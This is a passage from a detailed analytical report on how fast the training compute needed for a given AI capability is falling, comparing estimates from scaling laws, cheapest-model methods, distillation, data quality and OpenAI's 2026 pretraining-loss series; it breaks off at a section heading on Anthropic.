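Scher also removed each record-setting model in turn and refitted the lines. The rate stayed between 8× and 13× at a score of 15, where the line had six models, but ranged from 1.2× to 10,000,000× at a score of 10, where it had three. The median rate is therefore much more believable than the rate from any single line, and more believable than the mean, which extreme lines can pull upwards.

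### Missing and uncounted compute

Many leading closed models are missing from these lines because nobody outside the companies has a good estimate of their compute. OpenAI's o1 might have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, in which case including it would have made the line for that level start lower and fall less steeply.

Errors in compute estimates especially distort the method that fits a line to the models trained with the least compute. A model whose estimate is too low looks like a record and shifts the line, whereas one whose estimate is too high usually drops out. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave about 200× a year because a few outliers had wrong compute figures. Using only the models with the most reliable estimates lowers the median from 16× to 13×, while including every model raises it to 70×.

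Most compute figures also leave out post-training. Scher believes it added less than a tenth to the total for the vast majority of models in the data, but Grok 4 is an exception, and developers have come to rely more on post-training. Ho's survey cites an estimate that early reasoning models, which learn in post-training to work through a problem before answering, brought a gain of roughly 10× on science and mathematics benchmarks. A method that counts this gain but not the compute behind it will overstate efficiency. The 2024 scaling-law estimate counts neither the gain nor the compute, so it probably understates the overall fall in the compute needed for a capability.

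Distillation causes a similar problem, since the usual accounting includes the compute used to train the small model but not the large one it was trained to imitate. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of an earlier language model, BERT, for 3% of the training compute. Developers save that compute only if they can use BERT without having to train it first.

Some of the cost has moved from training models to running them. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outscored the company's Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about an eleventh of the training compute. Taken alone, this pair implies that the required training compute falls by about 47× a year. But the newer model generated about 60 million tokens to complete the index, while the older one generated 8.5 million. Scher estimates that these runs cost $38 and $3.40 respectively, and considers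 such sums too small to matter for judging catastrophic risks. The critic replied that running costs do matter for the tasks that make today's models economically useful. A forecast of when a laboratory can afford to train a model can leave out running costs, as long as the forecaster states the omission.

### What the tests measure

The Artificial Analysis index includes agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. Almost nobody trained models for such tasks in 2023, so older models score badly for the compute they used, and later progress looks faster than it was. Some of the older scores are also estimates of unclear origin.

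Developers may also train their models to score highly on well-known benchmarks. Ho and colleagues (2025) tested for this by comparing benchmarks on which leading developers report results with those on which they do not. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first group, but the difference was not statistically significant. With k at 0.168, 0.12 units is equivalent to doubling training compute, so if an inflation of that size built up in a single year, a true rate of 3× would look like 6×.

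Even with perfect scores, the estimated rate would depend on the level of capability chosen. In *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), Ho notes that the estimated halving time for image classifiers can differ tenfold depending on the performance threshold. Fitting a scaling law avoids the need to choose a threshold by averaging over all levels, but it requires a lot of data and relies on a formula that is unlikely to be exactly right.

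The rate also depends on the subject of the test. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the upper range of scores at each amount of pretraining compute, using about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026. The limits fitted to older models also held for newer ones on four of six benchmarks, but the limit for mathematical reasoning kept rising. The four stable limits are difficult to reconcile with a general fall in required compute of 10× a year, which should have pushed newer models past the old limits on any test with room for improvement. A rate estimated from mathematics benchmarks may therefore be much too high for other capabilities.

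### Laboratories of unequal quality

The 2024 scaling law assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that their methods clearly differ and that the resulting errors may not cancel out. Developers decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their methods are. One with excellent methods may stop at a modest training run because it is already ahead, while a weaker rival uses far more compute to keep up. Large runs then look less useful in the data than they are, and the fit attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time. If the developers with the best methods also do the largest training runs, the true rate of progress is higher than the estimate.

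Whitfill's evidence for an overestimate concerns β, the scaling-law exponent that describes how strongly extra data reduces loss. Experiments that keep the methods fixed put β at about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated about 0.04. Their formula for the exponential rate of progress has β in the denominator, so on a first pass that rate is about nine times too high. If the full correction applied, the yearly factor would fall from 2.7× to 1.1×, and the halving time would rise from 8.4 months to more than six years.

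Whitfill warns that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues had attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their data. Whitfill's simulations show that the bias can be large in either direction. A true growth rate of 45% a year appeared as 93% when developers with better methods tended to use less data (a correlation of −0.5), and as 16.5% when they tended to use more (+0.5). In a 2026 survey, Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

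Later work confirms that developers differ greatly. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and estimated a separate, constant level of efficiency for each major developer. Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as efficiently. Among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. After accounting for these differences, field-wide progress reduced the required compute 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or around 3.4-fold a year.

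The same data show much faster declines for the models trained with the least compute. Over roughly two years, the least compute needed to reach a low score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by a factor of 50 (about 7× a year) among ten major developers and by a factor of nearly 8,000 (about 90× a year) when small developers are included.

Because models vary so much, comparing only the models that needed the least compute can show progress even when there is none. The most efficient of a hundred models will usually beat the most efficient of ten, even if both groups use equally good methods on average. The record for the least compute therefore falls partly because developers release more models. The fitted equations largely avoid this problem because they also use data from typical models.

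### Recipes that stay private

The data also omit methods that developers keep secret. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) suggests that such methods could greatly reduce the required compute. The company, which is developing AI for programming, claimed in September that it could match DeepSeek V4 Pro Base with about 50 times less compute, at a cost of around $0.5 million. The DeepSeek model is one of the strongest open-weight models that have not been post-trained.

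Magic measured this by loss on text held back from training. The advantage varied with the text, from 21× on mathematics papers to 48× on private code and 127× on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Equal loss does not guarantee equal ability after post-training. After a short round of reinforcement learning, Magic's cheap model solved 31% of a set of competition mathematics problems, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had presumably received far more of this training, solved 65%. Magic had released neither the model nor the recipe when it announced the result.

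If Magic's figure is right, a developer needs far less compute than the lowest amount known from public models. Other developers would take 1.7 years to close a fiftyfold gap if public methods improved 10× a year, and 3.6 years if they improved 3× a year. How soon they benefit depends on whether Magic publishes its methods or others rediscover them.

### The estimates side by side

The table gives all the estimates as yearly factors. Those published as halving times or logarithms have been converted.

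| Estimate | Method | Central rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024), preprint | Scaling law with a time term | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× (95%) |
| Same preprint, ten best formulas pooled | Scaling law with a time term | 2.9× | 1.6× to 256× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2024), NeurIPS version | Scaling law with a time term | 2.8× | 1.5× to 64× (labelled 90%, later 95%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main estimate | C = k × log F + b, k from Llama models | 6× | 1× to 50× (across families) |
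| Same paper, k from all models | C = k × log F + b | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× (95%) |
| Same paper, ordinary regression | Capability on compute and date | 20× | 7× to 40× (95%) |
| Same paper, direct method | Cheapest model at each level | 10× | 2× to 400× (across levels) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons and compute | 3.5× | 1.9× to 37× (95%) |
| Mertens and colleagues | Regression with developer differences | about 3.4× | none given |
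| Scher, median | Cheapest model at each level | 16× | 2× to 30,000× (across levels) |
| Scher, weighted average | Cheapest model at each level | 57× | as above |
| Scher, overall judgement | Judgement | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) |
| Ho, survey for Epoch AI | Judgement | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

The ranges are not directly comparable. The 95% intervals mostly reflect the limited data and are valid only if the equation is right. The ranges across families or levels show how scattered the results were but have no probability attached. Only the two judgements are meant to allow for every source of error, including a mistaken method.

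Most of the fitted equations give about 3× to 6× a year, while the cheapest-model method gives 10× to 57×. Part of the gap comes from flaws in each method, but the methods also measure different things. The lowest estimates mostly describe improvement across the whole field, and one of them covers only text prediction up to 2023. The cheapest-model estimates describe how quickly the most efficient developers caught up with existing models from 2023 to 2025. An average of the two groups would describe neither. The catch-up rate is more relevant to forecasting how soon a small budget will reach an existing capability, but it is also noisier.

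Some of the evidence for a rate near 3× a year is weaker than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that three sources agree closely, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. But the 6-month figure comes from Dario Amodei's guess of "maybe ~4x/year", and the 7½-month figure comes from the falling price of using open-weight models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the price-based estimate as 3.2× a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5× to 6.8×. This estimate is a useful rough check, but it does not measure training. Policy writers have started to quote wider ranges, such as the 3× to 60× in *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI.

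Ho's central judgement of 10× a year covers all training compute, including post-training. Ho is more confident that required compute falls several-fold a year than in any specific figure, because different methods and individual cases support that broad conclusion. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on a test of general knowledge, which suggests a rate of 2× to 5× a year. Karpathy's retraining of GPT-2 implies a slower rate of 1.7× to 1.8× a year after excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, which is just below Ho's 80% interval.

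That interval is very wide for a forecast of several years. After three years, the required compute would have fallen by a factor of 8 at 2× a year and 125,000 at 50× a year. The corresponding spread for hardware is less than twofold.

Ho also finds the central figure of 10× a year hard to explain. DeepSeek released V3 almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate V3 should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two models' designs do not look that different. Ho suspects that much of the gain came from better data and from a few methods that save more compute in larger training runs. Researchers have begun to test this idea in small-scale experiments.

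## Whether measured gains apply to developers with small budgets

A published rate of 3× or 10× a year describes either the whole field or its most efficient developers. A forecaster who applies it to a university laboratory assumes that a new method saves the same fraction of compute in a $1,000 training run as in a $100 million one. That assumption fails for scale-dependent innovations, whose efficiency gains grow with the size of the run. Cheap training can also depend on data and stronger models that someone else paid for.

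### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain implied by Ho and colleagues' scaling law. They ran ablations, replacing a modern component of a small model with its older equivalent and measuring how much extra compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. The combined gain from everything they tested was less than 10×. They then included gains from other papers of about 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model on each token, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied together, the gains came to about 76×, or 1.5× a year from 2012 to 2023.

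They then trained whole families of models to see whether the gains changed with scale. One family used the transformer and another the LSTM, a leading design for language models before 2017. The transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. To each family they fitted this curve:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

C is the training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no amount of compute would remove. The exponent α was 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. The compute an LSTM needs to match the transformer's loss is proportional to the transformer's compute raised to the power of 0.093 ÷ 0.067, or about 1.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies the ratio of the LSTM's required compute to the transformer's by about 2.4.

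Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) quotes figures from an earlier version of the experiments. The transformer saved about 6× at 10¹⁵ operations and 28× at 10¹⁷. The extrapolated saving was 91× at the amount of compute researchers used when they introduced it in 2017.

Gundlach and colleagues found one other change whose benefit depends strongly on scale, a new rule for dividing compute between parameters and data. The "Kaplan" rule of 2020 put most of any extra compute into more parameters, while the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022 gave a much larger share to data. The two rules perform about equally at 10²⁰ operations, but at 1.3 × 10²² the newer one reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. Most other innovations saved roughly the same fraction of compute at every scale the team tested.

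The paper extrapolates to 1.3 × 10²² operations, its figure for a 2023 training budget, and estimates a total gain of 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. An earlier version, MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, extrapolates to 2 × 10²³ operations and attributes 91% of the gain to the same two changes.

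The experiments stop at around 10¹⁷ operations, so the extrapolation covers five or six orders of magnitude, and small errors in the exponents have large effects over that range. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the 3,360× would become 485× or 35,860×, even if the curve still matched the measured loss at 10¹⁶. The total also differs between versions of the paper, and is 6,930× in Gundlach and colleagues' abstract for the ICML conference. They warn that few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, and that better settings might narrow the gap. The finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is much more reliable than any estimate of its size at 10²³ operations.

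Josephson's team at the University of Chicago reached a similar conclusion with a larger model of 165 million parameters (Josephson 2025, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*). Three improvements that help at any scale together saved about 3.5×, while published estimates for improvements that need large amounts of compute range from 10× to 50× or more. The team tested only one model size, so it sorted methods into the two groups partly by which models had adopted them.

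### Apparent progress without new methods

When an innovation's advantage grows with scale, measured efficiency can rise every year without any new inventions. Suppose that the whole field switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018, changed nothing else, and kept enlarging its training runs until 2025. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold in that time, measured efficiency would rise 1.4× a year, but a developer whose runs stayed the same size would have gained nothing after 2018. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* uses a similar example to argue that Ho and colleagues' halving time of about eight months is mostly an artefact of their method.

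Gundlach and colleagues show how much the measured efficiency gain can depend on the choice of baseline. They imagine a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The efficiency of this series grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but does not grow relative to ordinary transformers, because they assume that the mixture-of-experts design is always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer.

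The 2× figure may be too simple. Forethought cites one paper that found a saving of 7× at 10²² operations and another that found 20× at 10²⁰, and the saving was still growing in both. If these findings are right, scale-dependent changes account for even more of the past gain than Gundlach and colleagues estimated.

Much of the apparent progress disappears when compute is held fixed. By Forethought's reading of the earlier results, efficiency rose 21,400× from 2017 to 2025 for training runs that grew over time (3.3× a year, doubling every 7 months), but only 155× for a run held at 10¹⁸ operations (1.9× a year, doubling every 13 months). Even at fixed compute, most of the gain came from the transformer, which small developers adopted long ago and can't gain from again.

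### A worked example with two developers

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives some made-up numbers that are useful here. An innovation saves 1.1× in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4× in a run of 10²⁵. On a chart of loss against compute, with both axes logarithmic, the old and new methods are two lines that start close together and spread apart. If the saving grows smoothly between the two points, it is:

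saving = 1.1 × (C ÷ 10²⁰)^0.112

C is the compute the old method would have needed. The formula gives about 1.8× at 10²² operations and 2.4× at 10²³. The table uses a price of $1.60 per 10¹⁸ operations for both runs, roughly what DeepSeek reported for V3.

| | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Run with the old method | 10²⁰ operations, $160 | 10²⁵ operations, $16 million |
| Saving | 1.1× | 4× |
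| Same result with the new method | 9.1 × 10¹⁹ operations, $145 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, $4 million |

A forecaster who measured the saving at the large developer and applied it to the small one would predict a cost of $40 instead of $145. The error compounds with each similar innovation. After three of them, the forecaster would expect the small developer's costs to have fallen by a factor of 64, when they would have fallen by a factor of about 1.3.

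But a forecast of when a small developer can match an existing frontier model depends on the size of run needed to reach that model's capability, whatever the developer's usual budget. If the old method needed 10²⁵ operations to reach some capability, the new method needs 2.5 × 10²⁴, whether a university or a large company does the training. The small developer still can't afford the run, but its price has fallen by the full factor of four.

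The overstatement appears later and is smaller. A second innovation of the same kind applies to a run that has already shrunk to 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, so it cuts compute by only 3.4×, and a third cuts it by 3.0×. Together the three cut compute by about 41×, compared with 64× at a constant rate, so the run costs about $390,000 instead of $250,000. Because the gains depend on scale, a constant-rate forecast is too optimistic for developers with small budgets, and the error grows as the required run approaches what they can afford. In this example the error is less than twofold, far below the 48-fold error for the small developer's own runs.

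Davidson points out that companies' way of measuring progress also limits the distortion. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. If its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the newer model, the measured gain is 3.3×. Running the 2026 methods on the 2025 budget might show a gain of 2.5×. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate why a rate built from year-to-year comparisons should be distorted much less than one that compares everything with the LSTM.

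Small developers also have trouble discovering scale-dependent methods, which can look useless or even harmful in small experiments. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, a change to the transformer that saves memory. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, so its value became clear only as models grew. A developer without the compute to test methods on large models has to wait until a larger developer publishes them or releases a model that uses them. Rates that include large developers' secret methods therefore overstate progress for everyone else.

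### How small a small run is

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for runs of 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to hardware. They conclude that algorithmic progress for smaller developers has been closer to the pace of hardware progress. At DeepSeek's price, though, a run of 10¹⁶ operations costs less than two cents. Karpathy's $73 would buy roughly 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, and a laboratory with $100,000 could buy about 6 × 10²², more than the 2023 compute budget to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated.

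Most developers that people call small would therefore already get most of the transformer's advantage. They are at a disadvantage with techniques that save more compute at 10²⁶ operations than at 10²², and no published experiment has measured that difference.

Among released models, efficiency gains have been large at training budgets that small developers can afford. In Mertens and colleagues' data on ten major developers, the first model to pass a low score on MMLU-Pro used about 10²³ operations in training, and the later model that passed it with the least compute used about 2.5 × 10²¹. Training the later model would cost about $4,000 at DeepSeek's price. Mertens and colleagues found that developers' private techniques and progress shared across the field contributed about equally to this fall in compute, but that higher training compute explained 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier.

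Mertens and colleagues also found weak, statistically insignificant evidence that developers of smaller models use compute more efficiently, possibly because cheap experiments are easier to repeat. These results seem to contradict Gundlach and colleagues, who found slow progress at small scale. This is partly because the two groups mean very different things by "small". Mertens and colleagues' results also reflect benefits that Gundlach and colleagues' experiments leave out, such as better data, post-training and the use of stronger models as teachers.

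### Gains from better data

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, measures progress with the data held constant. Since 2024, competitors have tried to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. The records, combined with earlier reproductions of GPT-2, suggest that the compute required fell about 1.6× a year from 2019 to 2026. A rough allowance for better data and better use of it raises the rate to about 2.2×. Some of the competitors' tricks probably wouldn't work in larger models, so even the lower figure may overstate the field's progress. However, the tricks do save compute for developers who train very small models.

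An experiment in September 2026 compared the gains from data and model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters chose one published model recipe and one public dataset, then trained models on combinations of them using 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations. They scored the models on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. At 10¹⁹ operations, replacing the 2019 dataset with the 2025 one reduced the compute needed for the same score by a factor of 12.0, while replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both at once gave a reduction of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years, less than the 44× obtained by multiplying the two separate gains.

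The choice of tests affects this result. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, scored lower than models trained on an older set of web pages linked from Reddit. This probably reflects the tests, which reward knowledge of ordinary English web text, more than the quality of the Pile. A coding benchmark would favour different data and might change how the gains are attributed.

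The 12.0× gain was measured at small scale, so it is poor evidence about the frontier, but it is directly relevant to someone with a few dollars to spend on training. A small model has little spare capacity and benefits from carefully selected training text, while a large one can absorb mediocre text and needs more text than a heavily filtered collection contains. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which found that filtering helps less as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. New model designs may also matter more at large scale, partly because many of them exist to keep very large runs stable.

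For larger runs, the evidence on how much better data helps is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues report that the creators of one 2024 dataset claimed a tenfold efficiency gain, but that most older web datasets in the same study were within a factor of three of one another at 10²⁰ to 10²² operations. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* contains a guess that better data contributed a factor of 8 to the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2, and better learning algorithms a factor of 5.

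If data accounts for most of the gain, as Ho's survey for Epoch AI suggests it might, the error in applying a frontier rate to small budgets depends on who has access to the data. Anyone can download a good public dataset, so its benefits reach small developers at once, and a frontier rate may even understate their gains. But the leading companies spend billions of dollars a year on material written by human experts, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. A rate that includes the benefits of that material is too fast for a developer who can't buy or copy it.

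### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation can transfer some of those benefits from a strong model, the teacher, to a smaller student. The student trains on the teacher's finished answers or on the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. These probabilities contain more information than ordinary text, which shows only the token that came next. The student can therefore reach a given score with less training than it would need on raw text alone.

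How much compute this saves depends on what the developer has to pay for. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) separates the cost into parts:

total compute = training the student + a × running the teacher + b × training the teacher

Here a and b are each 1 if the developer bears that cost and 0 if it does not. In a hypothetical example, a student model with 10 billion parameters learns from 1 trillion tokens, and its teacher has 100 billion parameters and trained on 10 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and running a model takes about two.

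| What the developer pays for | Compute (operations) |
|---|---|
| Training the student, with the teacher's outputs already stored | 6 × 10²² |
| Training the student and running the teacher | 2.6 × 10²³ |
| Training the student, running the teacher and training the teacher | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |

The last figure is about a hundred times the first. Under the usual accounting, a distilled model appears to need as little compute as in one of the first two rows, even if its developer also had to train the teacher. A large company can spread the teacher's training compute over many students. If it stored the teacher's outputs and trained a hundred such students from them, each student's share of the total would be about 1.2 × 10²³ operations.

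DistilBERT is a real example of this. Training it took 3% of the compute used to train BERT, but a developer who had to train BERT first would have used 103% and ended up with a slightly weaker model. Google had released BERT for anyone to download, so in practice developers needed only the 3%.

Synthetic data, text that a model has written or rewritten, works less directly. A teacher model can produce worked solutions or explanations, or paraphrase scarce text so that a student model sees it in several forms. To measure how much such extra text helps, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on repeated or paraphrased text. The benefit depended on the model's size and how much text it already had per parameter, and it levelled off as they added more. Their fitted formula implies that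 using compute to stretch the data helps less as models get larger and fresh data becomes more plentiful. Small models with little data therefore have the most to gain, but a saving measured on them shouldn't be assumed to hold for a frontier-sized run.

Small developers may depend on teacher models most for reasoning skills. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training reinforces the attempts that succeed, so a model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from. Forethought notes several papers in which small models stopped improving at a much lower level than large ones, though it considers the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive. A small model can still learn from solutions written by a larger one. A rate based on distilled models may therefore be about right for reasoning skills if the developer has a good teacher model, but much too fast otherwise.

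### Whether distilled models belong in the estimate

Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main estimate, while Scher included them. The argument for excluding them is that a student model's low training compute doesn't show what its training methods could achieve without a teacher. Including the student treats work that the teacher's developer paid for as an improvement in algorithms. Distillation also requires an existing teacher, so including distilled models would exaggerate how cheaply a developer could reach a capability for the first time.

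That objection is weaker against *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which is about how quickly others can repeat an existing capability. Once a capability exists, a teacher model usually does too. Even the critic who considered Scher's method unreliable agreed that 3× a year is too low an estimate for catching up.

We can't tell from the available data how much difference it makes to exclude distilled models. Excluding them barely changed Ho and colleagues' main estimate, but developers don't always disclose that they used a teacher. One reader of Scher's analysis pointed out that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, could be a distilled model. An estimate that excludes only the known cases probably still includes some of the effect of distillation.

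Scher's choice is the better default for forecasts of wide availability, because most of them concern capabilities that a frontier model already has. It is the wrong choice for a group that cannot use a suitable teacher model, either because the developer keeps the model private or because companies or governments restrict distillation. A forecaster who doesn't know which situation will apply can calculate a forecast for each and give each a probability.

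At Scher's median rate of 16× a year, the compute required falls about 4,100-fold in three years, but at the 3.4× a year that Mertens and colleagues found across the field, it falls 39-fold. If access to teacher models explained the whole difference, which is surely an exaggeration, a laboratory that lost this access at the start would need about a hundred times as much compute after three years as it had planned for.

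## Whether efficiency gains are accelerating

Published rates of efficiency growth mostly cover 2012 to 2025, and forecasters who project them forward assume that the rates will hold. Data that OpenAI and Anthropic released in late 2026 suggest that their progress sped up that year. But efficiency research uses a lot of computing, so the gains could slow if developers can no longer expand their computing as quickly.

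### What pretraining loss measures

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its pretraining loss is the average of this quantity over text that the developer kept out of training:

−ln(probability given to the actual next token)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 40% would have a loss of 0.92. At 50%, the loss would be 0.69. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, calls this loss "log-perplexity" and proposes it as a common measure for AI developers.

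A developer can measure loss on the same held-out text for every model it has trained, so the series of measurements doesn't end when a benchmark becomes too easy. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents the loss curve of Anthropic's models and states that loss also helps developers predict how strong a model will be after pretraining.

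Loss has a serious drawback for forecasting costs, because it doesn't distinguish better methods from greater use of compute. It depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by compute efficiency. If a developer's effective compute grows 15-fold in a year, the loss will be about the same whether the developer used 5 times as much compute with methods 3 times as efficient or 15 times as much compute with unchanged methods. Only the better methods make it cheaper to reproduce an older model, so a chart of loss against time is not enough to forecast costs unless it also gives the compute used to train each model.

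### OpenAI's series of 13 models

In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models (models before post-training) on a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. He thinks a similar burst of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

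Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected straight lines to the series for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on the fit, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times.

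Over a short range, each doubling of effective compute lowers the loss by about the same amount, so a slope seven times as steep implies about seven times as many doublings a year, not a yearly efficiency factor seven times as large. If effective compute doubled once a year before the break, it would double about seven times a year afterward, a factor of 128. If the compute used in training runs also grew tenfold a year, better methods would account for the remaining factor of about 13. The yearly doubling and the tenfold growth are invented figures, but they show how strongly the efficiency estimate depends on compute figures that outsiders don't have.

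Part of the break could also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the series may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, though OpenAI concedes that its held-out sample is small. Newer models may also train on more code, which would make them look better on a test made of code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the losses of 19 open-weight models on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, and found that the three were strongly correlated. This makes the emphasis on code a less likely explanation, at least for open-weight models.

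*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) draws the safer conclusion that pretraining still improves models. How much of that improvement comes from efficiency is a separate question.

### Recovery from a stall, and larger runs

Progress was very uneven during the slow period before 2026. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, about as much as the fitted line falls from 2022 to February 2026. Mowshowitz notes that it then changed little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models.

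gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that this stall explains most of the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The model that became GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months. OpenAI therefore had time to fix its pretraining problems, apply two years of ordinary human research, and then train one or more larger models on previously unused computing capacity. gw considers this the null hypothesis, which other explanations have to beat, but doesn't insist that it happened.

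If the recovery explanation is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide than either fitted slope. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to a loss of 0.76 around September 2026, the loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, which is twice the slope before the break and about a quarter of the slope after it.

Anthropic's curve is a partial check, because Anthropic did not have the same stall. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks this may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies use different test data, so their slopes are not directly comparable. Still, the contrast suggests that a good part of OpenAI's sevenfold change was recovery from its stall, and that both companies may have had a smaller speed-up.

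Larger training runs could also explain some of that common speed-up. Until recently, developers limited the size of their models because they lacked the hardware to serve very large ones to customers, and newer servers have eased that limit. A larger run would lower the loss at the frontier without making GPT-4 cheaper to retrain.

### Why capability indexes show no break

If pretraining improved so suddenly, capability scores should have jumped too. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, shows no break in early 2026. The METR Capability Index, used in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), shows no break then either.

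Part of the reason is that loss measures the model before reinforcement learning. Kaplan reports that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised capabilities but barely changed loss. Lorica gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

Ivanov estimated how much progress comes from such gains, using open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. A linear fit predicted each model's score on Epoch's index from its base model's loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models. About half of the progress (52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%) therefore did not show up in the loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

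In a note of December 5, 2026, Kinniment and two METR colleagues proposed a more specific explanation. Models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example when reasoning through a problem step by step. Models can use extra tokens on both capability indexes, but loss measures each prediction separately. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in their use of tokens before 2026 and more in raw prediction since then. The indexes could then rise steadily even as the loss curve bent. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and it reviews such notes less than its research reports.

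The steady indexes are a reason for forecasters not to raise the yearly rate anywhere near sevenfold. Developers may just have shifted effort between pretraining and post-training. The cost of matching an existing model depends on the combined gain from both, and the loss series covers only pretraining.

### Doubled progress at Anthropic

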